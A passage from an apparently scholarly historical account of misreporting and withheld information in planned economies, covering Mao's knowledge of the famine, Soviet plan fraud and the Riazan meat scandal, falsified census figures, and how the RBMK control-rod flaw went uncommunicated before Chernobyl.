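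The planners' own papers would provide better evidence. If the planners raised procurement in the autumn of 1959 despite having roughly accurate harvest estimates, the famine resulted from their priorities. If their estimates were far too high, false reports had misled them. Historians could also establish which provinces Beijing knew were in distress at a given date, then check whether it eased its demands on those provinces more than on others. They could start with the April 1959 report on fifteen provinces.

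The evidence suggests that how much Mao knew changed over time. In the autumn of 1958 the false reports misled him, although he was eager to believe them. By the following spring he had enough information to be suspicious, and he acted on some of it. After Lushan he punished the people who might have told him more. Bernstein concludes in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* that Mao "wilfully ignored" what he had learned in the first phase, and that he raised the subject of abnormal deaths again only in the spring of 1960, without applying the pressure needed to stop them. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, likewise finds that the failure of the Leap quickly became evident and that those responsible deliberately ignored it. Ó Gráda calls this "culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from knowingly starving millions.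 That judgement seems about right for the first year of the famine but too lenient for the last.

### Relief in 1961

The Xinyang report visibly shook Mao. He blamed class enemies among the local officials, but he also began to look for information outside the usual channels. He sent colleagues to different regions and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second most powerful man, went to his native Hunan in the spring of 1961 and came back a fierce critic of the Leap. Ó Gráda thinks China's leaders had relied too much on poorly supervised regional officials and, unlike Soviet leaders, had no secret police capable of checking on them.

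The government then reversed most of its policies. It lowered procurement, imported grain, sent millions of workers back to their villages and increased the area sown. Excess deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to 2 million in 1961, even though the average amount of grain left in the countryside was lower in 1961 than in any of the three previous years. Fan and colleagues take this as proof that the state could have reduced deaths earlier if it had known. That is probably largely true, but many of the weakest people had already died, and the party had given peasants more freedom to grow their own food.

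The statistics also improved briefly. Garnaut notes that the official population series agreed between late 1960 and early 1962, when the leadership wanted accurate figures. Later in the 1960s they diverged again, by more than they had during the Leap.

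## Soviet plan fraud and falsified statistics

China copied its planned economy from the Soviet Union, where managers had been padding production reports since at least the 1930s. This practice, called *pripiski* ("add-ons") in Russian and "plan fraud" by historians writing in English, means reporting non-existent output so that a factory or farm appears to have met its target. The Soviet leadership also knowingly published false figures of its own, above all about the size of the population.

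### Why false reports paid

Planners in Moscow set production targets for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories, farms and offices. A director's income and career depended mainly on the ratio of output to plan. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) reports that a factory director who missed the monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200%. Repeated failure could ruin a career. The director's deputies shared the bonuses, and local party secretaries needed successful farms and factories to win promotion, so the people best placed to notice a false report often gained from it.

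Managers had good reason to keep their lies small. Planners tended to raise the next year's target after a good result, so a manager who claimed too much would have to produce more, or lie more, the following year. In the 16 cases of fraud for which Harrison found the claimed figure, the median claim was 100.9% of the plan. Anyone in Moscow would have found such small exaggerations much harder to spot than the Chinese harvest claims of 1958.

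The main obstacle to overreporting output was the customer. Harrison's (2016) encyclopaedia entry, *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of a steelworks that reports 100 tons but delivers 70. This leaves the state purchaser and the factories waiting for the steel 30 tons short, and the factories may miss their own targets. Any of them could expose the fraud, so the steelworks has to keep them quiet, perhaps by promising to deliver the rest next month or by threatening to treat them even worse in future. Most Soviet plan fraud needed accomplices outside the enterprise, unlike the misreporting in Prendergast's model of yes-men, in which a single employee shades a report alone.

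### Methods, from the safest to the riskiest

The safest method of plan fraud was to hoard materials, equipment and even land without the planners' knowledge, and draw on them when output fell short. For example, a cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its 1958 crop on undeclared fields and so overstated its yields. Managers could do this without help from outsiders. In every such case that Harrison found, the manager had also committed other abuses, which an insider reported.

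Counting unfinished goods as finished was riskier, because the buyer had to sign for products that did not yet exist. Tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported on 31 August 1943 that it had fulfilled its August plan. It finished the August tanks on 15 September, and at the end of that month 44% of the September plan was still outstanding. The provincial party secretary did not report the shortfall but told the director to make it up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory claimed to have fulfilled 100.3% of the September plan, but it did not finish until the 15th. It then won third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the prize was undeserved, and their grumbling probably exposed the scheme.

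A manager too far behind to meet the plan could deliver inferior goods. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as complete although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roof. The year before, the city executive had secretly cut its own building plan, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a bonus of a million rubles. Buyers of shoddy goods often kept quiet because they could not prove the defect or feared worse treatment, but the apartments' future residents had no such reason to keep quiet and complained loudly.

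The largest schemes involved selling farm produce that did not exist, or selling the same produce several times. In November 1960 the farms of Ovruch, a district in Ukraine, were short of potatoes. The state procurement office gave them receipts for 2,000 tons, supposedly in storage until spring, and paid them 680,000 rubles at the official buying price of 340 rubles a ton. In the spring there were no potatoes, so the farms paid 1.4 million rubles to buy back the missing 2,000 tons at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. On paper the farms had delivered their quota and the office had bought and resold it at the planned profit. In fact the farms lost 720,000 rubles, and the industrial cities of eastern Ukraine did not receive the potatoes meant for them.

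Other farms used real produce more than once. In December 1958 officials in the Krasnyi Kholm district, north of Moscow, sent farm agents to buy dairy products from shops in Moscow and Leningrad, which the farms then delivered to the state as their own. The agents obtained only a ton and a half. Such schemes were especially risky because they needed many participants and because neighbouring districts with the same shortage tried to buy the same goods.

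Harrison took the cases that party investigators had confirmed and sorted them by method. The averages in the last column are based on very few cases, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Method | Cases | Share in agriculture | Average fraud as a share of the annual plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stocks and reserves | 5 | 20% | 3% (1) |
| Unfinished goods | 21 | 0% | 7% (12) |
| Poor quality and other simple fraud | 15 | 20% | 17% (4) |
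| Fictitious or repeated sales | 23 | 96% | 18% (9) |

Another 31 cases were too poorly described to classify, and a few involved more than one method.

### What the archives can show

Until the Soviet archives opened, researchers relied on censored newspapers and on interviews with emigrants who had worked in the Soviet economy. The emigrants generally agreed that small frauds were widespread and large ones rare. "Nobody complains about small errors," one told the economist Susan Linz. A former ministry official told the British researchers Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson that serious people did not falsify reports because someone was always checking.

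Harrison's archival evidence comes from court cases and Communist Party investigations. In July 1946 a secret government decree ordered courts to stop treating plan fraud leniently, and 160 trials followed between October 1946 and June 1947. The justice ministries of the Soviet republics summarised 59 of these trials for Moscow, covering 163 defendants and offences dating from 1943 to 1947. The files of the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members, contain 101 investigations of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962. The commission upheld 88 of them, involving 454 people.

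These frauds were large. Where the files give a figure, the average false claim covered 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party investigations. The average loss to the state was about 124,000 rubles in the trials and nearly 1.7 million in the party cases, when monthly wages were between 570 and 1,000 rubles. The emigrants could still be right, because serious cases are probably over-represented in both sources. Russia's justice ministry listed 121 trials and described only a quarter of them, and the control commission took up about a thousand of the more than 10,000 petitions it received each year in the late 1950s.

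To estimate how many small frauds escaped notice, Harrison borrowed a ratio from research on scientific misconduct. In a review of surveys, 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating data and 34% to lesser offences, or 17 lesser offenders for each serious one. If Soviet managers behaved similarly, the authorities recorded a third of all major frauds, and 95 of every 100 recorded frauds were major, then for every 100 recorded frauds there were 285 major frauds and 4,845 minor ones. Only 5 of those minor frauds, about one in a thousand, would appear in the records.

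This shows how small a fraction the archives could contain, but it is not a reliable measurement, because the one-third detection rate is an assumption and nobody knows whether Soviet factory managers resembled modern scientists. Harrison also noticed that the trials included surprisingly few groups of three to five defendants. He inferred that groups of this size were best at hiding fraud because they were large enough to cover for one another and small enough to stay loyal. But prosecutors may also have had their own reasons for charging either one or two people or a whole ring.

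### Equal or unequal cheating

Even if all Soviet managers overstated their output, economists could still have measured growth, provided the percentage of overstatement stayed constant. The economist Alec Nove proposed in 1956 that it did, and called this the law of "equal cheating". Suppose output rises from 100 to 110 and managers add 5% in both years. They report 105 and 115.5, so measured growth is still 10%. If they add 10% in the second year instead, they report 121, and growth appears to be about 15%.

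Shenfield disagreed with Nove, arguing in a 1983 study that managers would cheat more when plans were more ambitious. The party investigations provide some support for this, since they cluster in three waves: one during the war, one in Stalin's last years and the largest around 1960. Harrison considered whether the waves merely reflected stricter policing. If they did, the average recorded fraud should have become smaller as cases rose, because inspectors in a crackdown start pursuing minor offences they previously ignored. Instead, each additional case in a year was associated with an increase of more than 10% in the value of the frauds. In 1961 the control commission also apologised for having paid too little attention to warnings about false reports in agriculture.

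Nove's law therefore looks wrong, though the evidence is thin, with fewer than five cases a year for the whole Soviet Union. Shenfield's explanation is incomplete. Harrison could not link the waves to any obvious economic shock and suspects that managers copied one another. The methods also changed from wave to wave, from fraud involving unfinished goods during the war to fictitious farm sales under Khrushchev, who led the party from 1953.

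### Inspectors and informers

The Soviet leadership knew its managers lied. Stalin relied on a small group of agencies to tell him the truth, including the planners, the statisticians, the police and the party control commission. But even when these agencies found fraud, party members could not stand trial until the party had expelled them, which it seldom wanted to do. In four-fifths of the cases the control commission confirmed, the offenders received at most a transfer to another post, and the commission considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no connection between the size of a fraud and the penalty.

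Soviet officials had several reasons not to punish managers who faked plan results. Competent managers were scarce, and Stalin had learned during the Great Terror of 1937–38 how much harm killing them did. Superiors had often shared in the fraud, or might keep evidence of a subordinate's offence to use as leverage. Many targets were also impossible to meet honestly, and punishing everyone who had faked them would have drawn attention to the planners' mistakes.

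The trials of 1946–47 were much harsher. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first four months and sentenced four to death. But even then political value seems to have protected some defendants. Controlling for the size of the fraud and the number of accomplices, Harrison found that ringleaders tried in Russia received sentences almost two years shorter than ringleaders tried in other republics. A manager who cheated was thus very likely to go unpunished, but ran a small risk of a terrible punishment.

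People who reported fraud had little protection. The sociologist Nicholas Lampert, who studied Soviet whistle-blowers in the 1980s, found that leaders praised them in principle but colleagues and immediate superiors retaliated against them. A 1947 law on theft of state property made it a crime not to report a known theft, which suggests that few people reported theft voluntarily.

### The Riazan meat affair

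In the late 1950s Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to match American meat consumption by 1965, which required national meat deliveries to rise from about 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. He chose Riazan, a farming province south-east of Moscow, to lead the campaign because its party leader, Aleksei Larionov, had apparently tripled milk production in five years. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) shows that officials had faked part of the milk record.

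In late December 1958 the provincial party pledged 75,000 tons of meat for 1959, against a plan of 51,000. Larionov telephoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later an official from Moscow arrived with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to double the pledge to 150,000 tons, or "three plans" in a single year. *Pravda* put the new pledge on its front page, and in February Khrushchev came to Riazan to praise it.

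By 1 October 1959 the province was still 25,000 tons short of its second plan. Over the next ten days 26,300 tons appeared in the reports. There weren't enough cattle left for a third plan, so Larionov summoned the district party secretaries. He first secured promises from his closest allies, then asked the others one by one, in front of everybody, whether they would deliver. They all said yes, without having to explain how. A special "meat commission" then telephoned the districts at night with new demands and took livestock from farms and private households. In December Riazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons.

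Investigators later established where the meat had come from.

| Source | Tons |
|---|---|
| Riazan's own production | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought on markets, often outside the province | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted in 1959 but left on farms for later delivery | 31,200 |
| Transactions in which no meat changed hands | at least 16,800 |

The purchases were legal, but they cost the province 237 million rubles and did not add to the country's meat supply. Counting cattle early was also partly legal, since a government resolution allowed farms to report underweight animals at once and fatten them for the following year, but Riazan counted some of these animals twice and invented others. In the last category, which was outright fraud, shops sold meat back to farms, the farms delivered it to the state again, and soon only the receipts were circulating. Gorlizki thinks the official estimate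 for this category is too low.

Moscow had several chances to discover the fraud. In the spring of 1959 inspectors from the agriculture ministry found false receipts on 11 state farms, but Larionov and two colleagues travelled to Moscow and had the inquiry stopped. In October the deputy head of Russia's statistical office became suspicious of the sudden 26,300 tons and sent two officials to Riazan. Larionov demanded their recall and got it. The head of the provincial KGB asked Larionov for permission to investigate anonymous letters about one district, and Larionov refused.

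In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev and the party control commission. He said that shops and farms had fulfilled the plan by exchanging papers for a few days, and asked, "Where is the meat?" The district party secretary called a meeting of 43 people, where 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate. The secretary also collected more than sixty signatures from local dignitaries denying the charge, and Evtiukhin backed down. Averkii Aristov, the official in Moscow responsible for Russia's provinces, later recalled a warning from another district that had been convincing, but that about sixty people had also denied in writing. "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?" he asked. The signatures showed only that it was unsafe to refuse to sign, as in Kuran's account of preference falsification.

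Larionov had promised 200,000 tons for 1960. He was drinking heavily, and by the summer he could no longer contain the rumours. On 22 September 1960, the day before his expected dismissal, he killed himself. The province's collective farms owed 350 million rubles and had 2.6 million in the bank. Many could not pay their members, who stopped coming to work.

The party leadership then issued a false figure of its own. At a meeting in early December Dmitrii Polianskii, a member of the party's ruling Presidium, said openly that Riazan had delivered 60,000 tons and had never completed a second plan. A week later, to protect Khrushchev's reputation, Aristov sent provincial leaders an account saying it had completed two. No one in Riazan faced criminal charges, and the party expelled only five leading officials there, but investigations in other provinces led to the largest purge of provincial leaders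 since Stalin. Aristov lost his post. When the Presidium removed Khrushchev in 1964, his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, told him he was to blame for Riazan.

The false reports may have prevented a worse disaster. Harrison points out that Larionov could have met more of his pledge honestly by slaughtering even more cattle, which would have left the country with less meat in later years. In the Chinese famine, by contrast, the state took grain based on harvests that did not exist. Yet Riazan still slaughtered a lot of livestock, and Larionov's reported success encouraged other provinces to make similar promises.

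### Why Kirov cheated less

Gorlizki compared Riazan with Kirov, another farming province that supplied Moscow. Kirov's leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, competed with Larionov for the title of national meat champion and bullied his subordinates at least as hard. In 1960 he raised an already ambitious pledge from 130,000 to 180,000 tons without consulting anyone. Kirov also bought a lot of meat, a practice Khrushchev had authorised. But in 1959 it counted only 3,100 tons of cattle early, a tenth of Riazan's figure, and fewer than 1,000 tons came from transactions in which no meat changed hands.

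Larionov protected and promoted the district secretaries he relied on, and 15 of the 18 closest to him kept their posts from 1956 to 1960. Pcheliakov, by contrast, replaced 40 district first secretaries in 1954–55 alone, in a province with 42 districts. Gorlizki argues that Kirov's officials did not trust one another enough to commit serious fraud together. They also informed on their leader more readily. In 1960 the Central Committee received 5,281 complaints from the province, many of them about Pcheliakov.

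Fear may therefore prevent some kinds of false reporting by making accomplices hard to find, which Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma doesn't allow for. But fear did not make Pcheliakov well informed. After his fall, the head of the provincial government said that slaughtering every animal would not have produced 180,000 tons and that Pcheliakov had refused to listen. Two provinces are also a small sample, and trust within Riazan was only one difference between them. Larionov also had friends in Moscow who had twice called off inspectors, which must have made fraud look safer.

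### The census of 1937

Stalin began falsifying population figures after the famine of 1932–33, which followed his forced merger of peasant holdings into collective farms and killed about 7 million people. In January 1934 he told a party congress that the Soviet Union had 168 million inhabitants. His statisticians had estimated 160.5 million and found that the population had fallen in 1933. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) cites the memoirs of the statistician Mikhail Kurman, who wrote that Stalin had added about 8 million himself. When the head of the statistical administration raised the matter, Stalin replied that he knew which figure to give.

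The census of January 1937 was exceptionally thorough, according to Merridale (1996) in *The 1937 census and the limits of Stalinist rule*, and one of its organisers put the undercount at little more than half a percent. On 11 February Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistical administration, gave Stalin the preliminary result. In his *Report on the Census*, Kraval (1937) put the population at 162,003,225 and admitted that this was well below expectations.

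Kraval presented the figure as favourably as he could. He blamed the gap on badly kept registers of births and deaths and pointed out that the Soviet population had grown faster since 1926 than those of Britain, Germany, France and the United States. He attributed losses in the farming regions of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia to resistance by rich peasants and never mentioned famine. The true total still reached Stalin, with a list of the regions where people were missing.

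Stalin rejected the census count. According to von Geldern's *The Lost Census*, the government suppressed the results and announced in September that the organisers had grossly violated the principles of statistical science. The police arrested Kraval and many of his colleagues. Three successive heads of the statistical administration were executed during the Terror. *Russia's New Census*, a newspaper report from Moscow in August 1938, repeated the official charge that Kraval had led a "gang of wreckers" who falsified the count.

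The government held another census in January 1939. The new head of statistics reported a preliminary total of 167.3 million to Stalin on 10 February, according to *Censuses on the brink of the War*, a history of the two counts. A month later Stalin announced 170 million, and the official result became 170.6 million. Tolts estimates the deliberate exaggeration at about 3 million. The statisticians had learned to publish a suitable figure, although they still gave Stalin the lower one privately.

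Later leaders also distorted and withheld statistics, though with less violence. In 1967 Brezhnev declared that average life expectancy had reached 70 years, just as it was starting to decline. The statistical office supported his figure by choosing an unusual one-year period and rounding up. When infant mortality rose from 26.4 to 31.4 per thousand births between 1973 and 1976, the office stopped publishing the rate.

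### Growth on paper

Besides plan fraud, hidden price increases also inflated official figures for economic growth. Soviet statisticians measured output in supposedly constant prices, but factories could introduce slightly altered products at much higher prices, and the increase then counted as growth. In February 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, the journalist Vasilii Seliunin and the economist Grigorii Khanin published an article on the problem in the magazine *Novyi mir*. Official statistics showed national income growing about ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985. Khanin, who relied heavily on physical quantities to avoid the distorted prices, estimated that it had grown six- or sevenfold.

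Western estimates were also far below the official ones. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison, 2002) compares three series of growth estimates for the postwar decades. The official series shows growth of 6 to 8% a year in the 1960s and 3.5% in the early 1980s. Over the same period, the CIA's estimates fall from nearly 5% to under 2%, and Khanin's from 4% to less than 1%. Economists can now test dictatorships' growth claims against satellite images of night-time lights, but Khanin and the CIA had to start from the Soviet Union's own data.

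Khanin and Harrison still disagree about Soviet growth. In his 2016 article *Whether soviet economy needs to be protected by the crafty figures?*, Khanin defended his estimates and argued that the CIA had exaggerated Soviet growth. Harrison prefers the CIA's series because its methods were more transparent, and he warns against trusting a Soviet statistic merely because it is lower than others. He also doubts that plan fraud distorted the growth figures much over the long run. Many frauds only moved reported output from one month to another, and investigators often had the false amounts removed from the records. The figures for particular years may still be badly wrong.

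### How far the leaders were misled

Soviet leaders misled others about population far more than they were misled themselves. Blum (1996), in *Society, Politics and Demography*, found that Soviet statisticians often passed on their data undistorted, and considers it impossible that politicians did not know about the famine of 1933. Stalin could read the true population totals in both 1937 and 1939, so a more honest statistical office would have told him nothing new, though it might have told his officials and the public a good deal.

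Officials in Moscow expected some padding in production figures and could roughly allow for it. Larger frauds tended to come to light when potatoes failed to arrive or apartments had no roofs. Even the Riazan meat fraud lasted less than two years, and official statistics later showed slightly less meat for 1960 and 1961 than for 1959. All three growth series show the economy slowing, so leaders who read only the official one would have known this but could have greatly underestimated how serious the slowdown was.

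Khrushchev seems to have sincerely believed Riazan's total for a time, though he had contributed to the error. The tripled pledge came from Moscow in his name, and according to the meat commission's chairman, he personally approved counting 31,200 tons of undelivered cattle. His colleagues protected Larionov from inspectors. None of this proves that Khrushchev knew the total was false, and it would have been odd for him to stake his reputation on a figure he expected to be exposed.

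Secrecy also caused ignorance well beyond the leadership. Merridale notes that the state hid information from itself by forbidding workers in defence plants to tell the 1937 census takers accurately where they worked or what they did. By the late 1970s, according to Tolts, figures on homicide, suicide and deaths from plague or cholera were state secrets, and only a few people even inside the statistical administration were allowed to work with them.

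## Chernobyl: a reactor flaw kept from its operators

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl power station, about 100 kilometres north of Kiev, exploded during a safety test. The reactor's designers knew that its emergency shutdown system could briefly raise its power, but its operators did not. The designers had written to the power stations about the problem two years before the accident. Soviet factories and farms had sent Moscow many false figures, but the more important failure at Chernobyl was that people at the top withheld most of the warning from those below them.

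Much of the technical evidence comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. An annex reprints the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg, who had worked at Chernobyl and became its chief engineer after the accident. He was therefore not entirely neutral between the reactor's designers and its operators, but the advisory group accepted most of his commission's findings.

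### Steam, xenon and graphite

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. In an RBMK, more than 1,600 vertical tubes containing uranium fuel run through a large stack of graphite. Water flows up through the tubes and boils, and the steam drives the turbines. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The graphite slows these neutrons, which makes them more likely to split atoms. The water carries away the heat, but it also absorbs some of the neutrons.

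Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than liquid water. In most Western power reactors, water also slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if too much water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons with or without water, so extra steam leaves more of them free to split uranium. More steam means more power, which makes more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids", and a reactor that behaves this way has a positive void coefficient.

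Reactivity measures how strongly a chain reaction tends to grow. It is zero when power is steady. A small fraction of the neutrons, written β, appear only seconds or longer after an atom splits, and this delay gives machines and operators time to respond. If reactivity exceeds β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power may multiply many times within a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that if a large pipe burst and the core lost its water, reactivity would rise to 2β and then turn negative, so the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations in the 1980s instead gave a rise to 5β and a runaway reaction.

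Measurements had pointed to the larger effect since the 1970s. A new RBMK contained about 200 extra absorbers to restrain its fresh fuel, and the operators removed them as the fuel burned up. At the first RBMK, near Leningrad, the effect of steam rose from −0.22β with 211 of these absorbers to +5.1β with 32. At normal power, the tendency of hot uranium to capture more neutrons without splitting outweighed the effect of steam. At low power the effect of steam could be larger, but Shteynberg's commission found no calculations or measurements of the void coefficient below half power.

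Operators controlled the fourth reactor with 211 absorbing rods. The operating reactivity margin is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. The rules required the chief engineer's permission to operate with a margin below 26, and an immediate shutdown if it fell below 15. A low margin made the steam effect stronger and the shutdown system weaker, but the operators thought the limit was there to help them keep the power even across a core nearly 12 metres wide. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, they seem to have believed that 15 rods' worth was safe however they arranged the rods. They also had no dial for the margin, and a computer some 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

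Most of the control rods had a 4.5-metre graphite section hanging below the absorber, which kept water out of the channel and made the rod more effective. The core was 7 metres high. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction in the lower part of the core grew stronger while the absorber was just entering at the top. The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so they took about three seconds to push out the lower water and 18 seconds to insert fully.

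Engineers called this the positive scram effect (a scram is an emergency shutdown). Research after the accident showed that its size depended on how many rods the operators had raised.

| Margin when the scram begins | What the rods do |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Reduce reactivity strongly |
| About 15 rods | Reduce it by less than β in the first 6 seconds |
| 7 rods | Increase it for the first 8 seconds |

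### The test

If the station lost its outside electricity, its diesel generators would take time to start. The engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning could power the cooling pumps in the meantime, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without passing this test, and trials at the station in 1982, 1984 and 1985 had been inconclusive.

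The operators began to reduce power at 01:06 on 25 April, with a margin of 31 rods. By about seven in the morning, the computer calculated a margin of 13.2. The rules required them to shut the reactor down, but they kept it running. They had some reason to doubt the figure, because the calculation left out 12 automatic rods. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test programme required. Then the controller of the Kiev grid asked for a delay because the city needed the electricity, and the reactor ran at half power until 23:10 with its emergency cooling still off. A new shift took over at midnight.

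At 00:28, while an engineer was switching between two automatic control systems, the reactor's heat output fell from about 500 megawatts to 30. Nobody has established exactly why. The test programme called for at least 700 megawatts, but xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the reactor, as it does for hours after a drop in power. To compensate, the operators raised more and more control rods. By about one o'clock they had reached 200 megawatts and could get no higher. The staff, under the deputy chief engineer Anatolii Dyatlov, decided to run the test at that level.

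They also started two more pumps, so all eight were running. The strong flow left very little steam in the core, but the water entering it was only about 3°C below boiling, so even a small rise in power would produce a lot of steam near the bottom. At 01:22:30 the computer saved a record of the reactor's state. Specialists at the Smolensk station later calculated from it that the margin had been 8 rods, a figure nobody in the control room had at the time.

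The test began at 01:23:04, when the operators cut off steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed, and the flow of water fell by 10 to 15% over the next half-minute. The instruments showed nothing that required action. At 01:23:40 an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button. Shteynberg's commission could not establish why, but he may simply have been ending the test.

Three seconds later alarms signalled that power had passed 530 megawatts and was climbing fast. The fuel in the lower part of the core overheated and broke up, and several tubes burst. The space around the core could withstand the steam from only two burst tubes. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, which tore the other tubes and jammed the rods about halfway down. In the log for 01:24, the engineer recorded severe shocks and rods that had stopped short of the bottom.

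Specialists disagreed about whether the rods alone could have done this. The Kurchatov Institute, the scientific adviser for the RBMK, compared 13 possible causes with the recorded data and found that only the rod effect fitted. The institute that had designed the reactor agreed that the rods shifted power towards the bottom, but calculated that the surge was too small to break the fuel. It suspected an additional cause, such as a pump failure. Shteynberg's commission answered that the calculations were too sensitive to be conclusive, because a 20% change in the assumed starting conditions made the difference between a 31-fold and a 64-fold rise in power in 6.5 seconds. The advisory group thought it did not matter whether the rods had finally triggered the accident, since the flaw existed and could have caused it.

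### Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first Leningrad reactor destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. Before the accident the operators had let the margin fall well below 15 rods. *Аварія на Ленінградській АЕС (1975) у контексті передумов Чорнобиля* (Yusov, 2024), a Ukrainian study of the episode, gives a key role to the engineer at the controls, Mikhail Karrask. But the specialists who reviewed the reactor's safety the next year concentrated on its design. The Kurchatov Institute wanted a second, faster shutdown system to counter the effect of steam, but ten years later nobody had built one.

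The reviewers' concerns led to new rules, including the limits on the margin, but the reasons for them did not reach the stations' staff. In an article for Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov wrote that staff at Chernobyl and the other RBMK stations thought the limits were meant to help keep the power even. He said the reactor's documentation did not mention that a low margin could make the emergency system endanger the reactor instead of protecting it. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, questioned the station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, on 3 July 1986, he said he had not known the reason for the 15-rod limit, or that something similar had happened at Leningrad in 1975. A translated record of the session appears in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986).

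Physicists measured the rod effect directly in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to a start-up report translated by the website Forgotten Chernobyl, lowering 24 emergency rods at first raised reactivity by a small amount, 0.03β. When the physicists dropped all the rods together, including some that were already partly in the core, they saw no increase. This reassuring result depended on the partly lowered rods, of which there were hardly any on the night of the accident.

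The physicists had noticed a slightly smaller effect when testing single rods at Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors. The Chornobyl NPP's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, confirms that the problem was documented in December 1983, during start-up tests of the reactor that later exploded. Some people at the station must therefore have known about it, even if they never told the operators.

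On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute wrote that the effect was extremely dangerous. It gave the example of a reactor that had dropped to half power, where a scram might add reactivity, and predicted that a proper analysis would find other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting the number that operators could fully raise. In February 1984 the chief designer's institute told all the RBMK stations that it intended to impose such a limit. Under the limit, operators could fully raise no more than 150 rods, and the rest would have to reach at least half a metre into the core.

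The limit never entered the operating rules, and INSAG-7 records that it was apparently forgotten. Shteynberg's commission also thought the proposed limit too weak, since operators could have obeyed it with a margin of only 3 to 5 rods. Still, explaining why the limit was necessary might have been enough to stop the test. The 1984 letter described a coming restriction but did not make clear that the emergency button could blow up the reactor, which its writers had probably not realised themselves. The commission believed that the designers knew of the defects but had never calculated how bad the consequences could be.

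### Why nobody corrected it

Most of those who knew about the effect seem to have assumed that so many rods would never be fully raised at once, which the rules appeared to guarantee. One Soviet specialist later wrote that years of accident-free work with military reactors had convinced the industry that correct instructions were enough to ensure safety.

Corrections were also expensive and reduced electricity output. An early design from 1965 had absorbers 7 metres long, enough to cover the whole core, and 68 emergency rods. In the final design most of the absorbers were 5 metres long, and the first reactors had 21 emergency rods. The designers wrote that a fast, complete shutdown in response to every alarm was unacceptable because the stations supplied so much of the grid's power, and they preferred to reduce power in a controlled way wherever possible. Highly burnt fuel was economical,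 but it made the void coefficient worse. In 1977 the chief designer proposed that a scram should also push the short rods up from below, which would have offset the rod effect. Most RBMK reactors, including Chernobyl's fourth, never received this change.

Responsibility was split between two ministries. The RBMK was designed by the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made nuclear weapons and had a deliberately uninformative name. The Ministry of Energy ran most of the stations. *Producing Power*, Schmid's (2015) history of the Soviet nuclear industry, examines how these arrangements developed. In a review of the book, the historian Alex Wellerstein contrasts the secretive weapons specialists with the energy planners and operators, who had their own habits and concerns. Bryukhanov was trained in thermal power and his chief engineer in electrical power. They relied on the designers to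 tell them what a reactor might do.

The inspectors could not make up for this. Until 1983 or 1984 they belonged to the weapons ministry themselves. The 1974 safety code required designers to avoid a positive power coefficient or prove that the reactor was safe with one. It also required them to list every departure from the code. The designers of Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors listed none, and the regulators approved the plans in 1975. Because there were officially no violations, nobody had to compensate for any or warn the operators.

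Unlike China's leaders during the famine, the Soviet leaders had a secret police, the KGB, that could report on every other organisation, but it did not help them much here. In 1979 its chairman, Andropov, told the Central Committee that pillars at the station were up to 150 millimetres out of line and that builders had buried damaged waterproofing (*KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl*, Andropov, 1979). He warned that the flaws could lead to accidents, but sent the memo only "for purposes of information", and the Central Committee filed it away. The collection *Chernobyl tragedy in documents and materials* quotes a KGB finding that the station had 29 emergency shutdowns between 1977 and 1981, only eight of them caused by staff, and that repeated complaints about unreliable control equipment had achieved nothing. In August 1984 Colonel Turko passed on specialists' doubts about the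 reactors' reliability to the KGB office in Pripyat, the town beside the station (*Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*, Turko, 1984).

These reports dealt largely with construction and equipment, and the KGB sent them through its own secret channels, where they could not help operators at the controls. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site that examined the files, concluded that the KGB put the search for enemies ahead of nuclear power.

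### After the explosion

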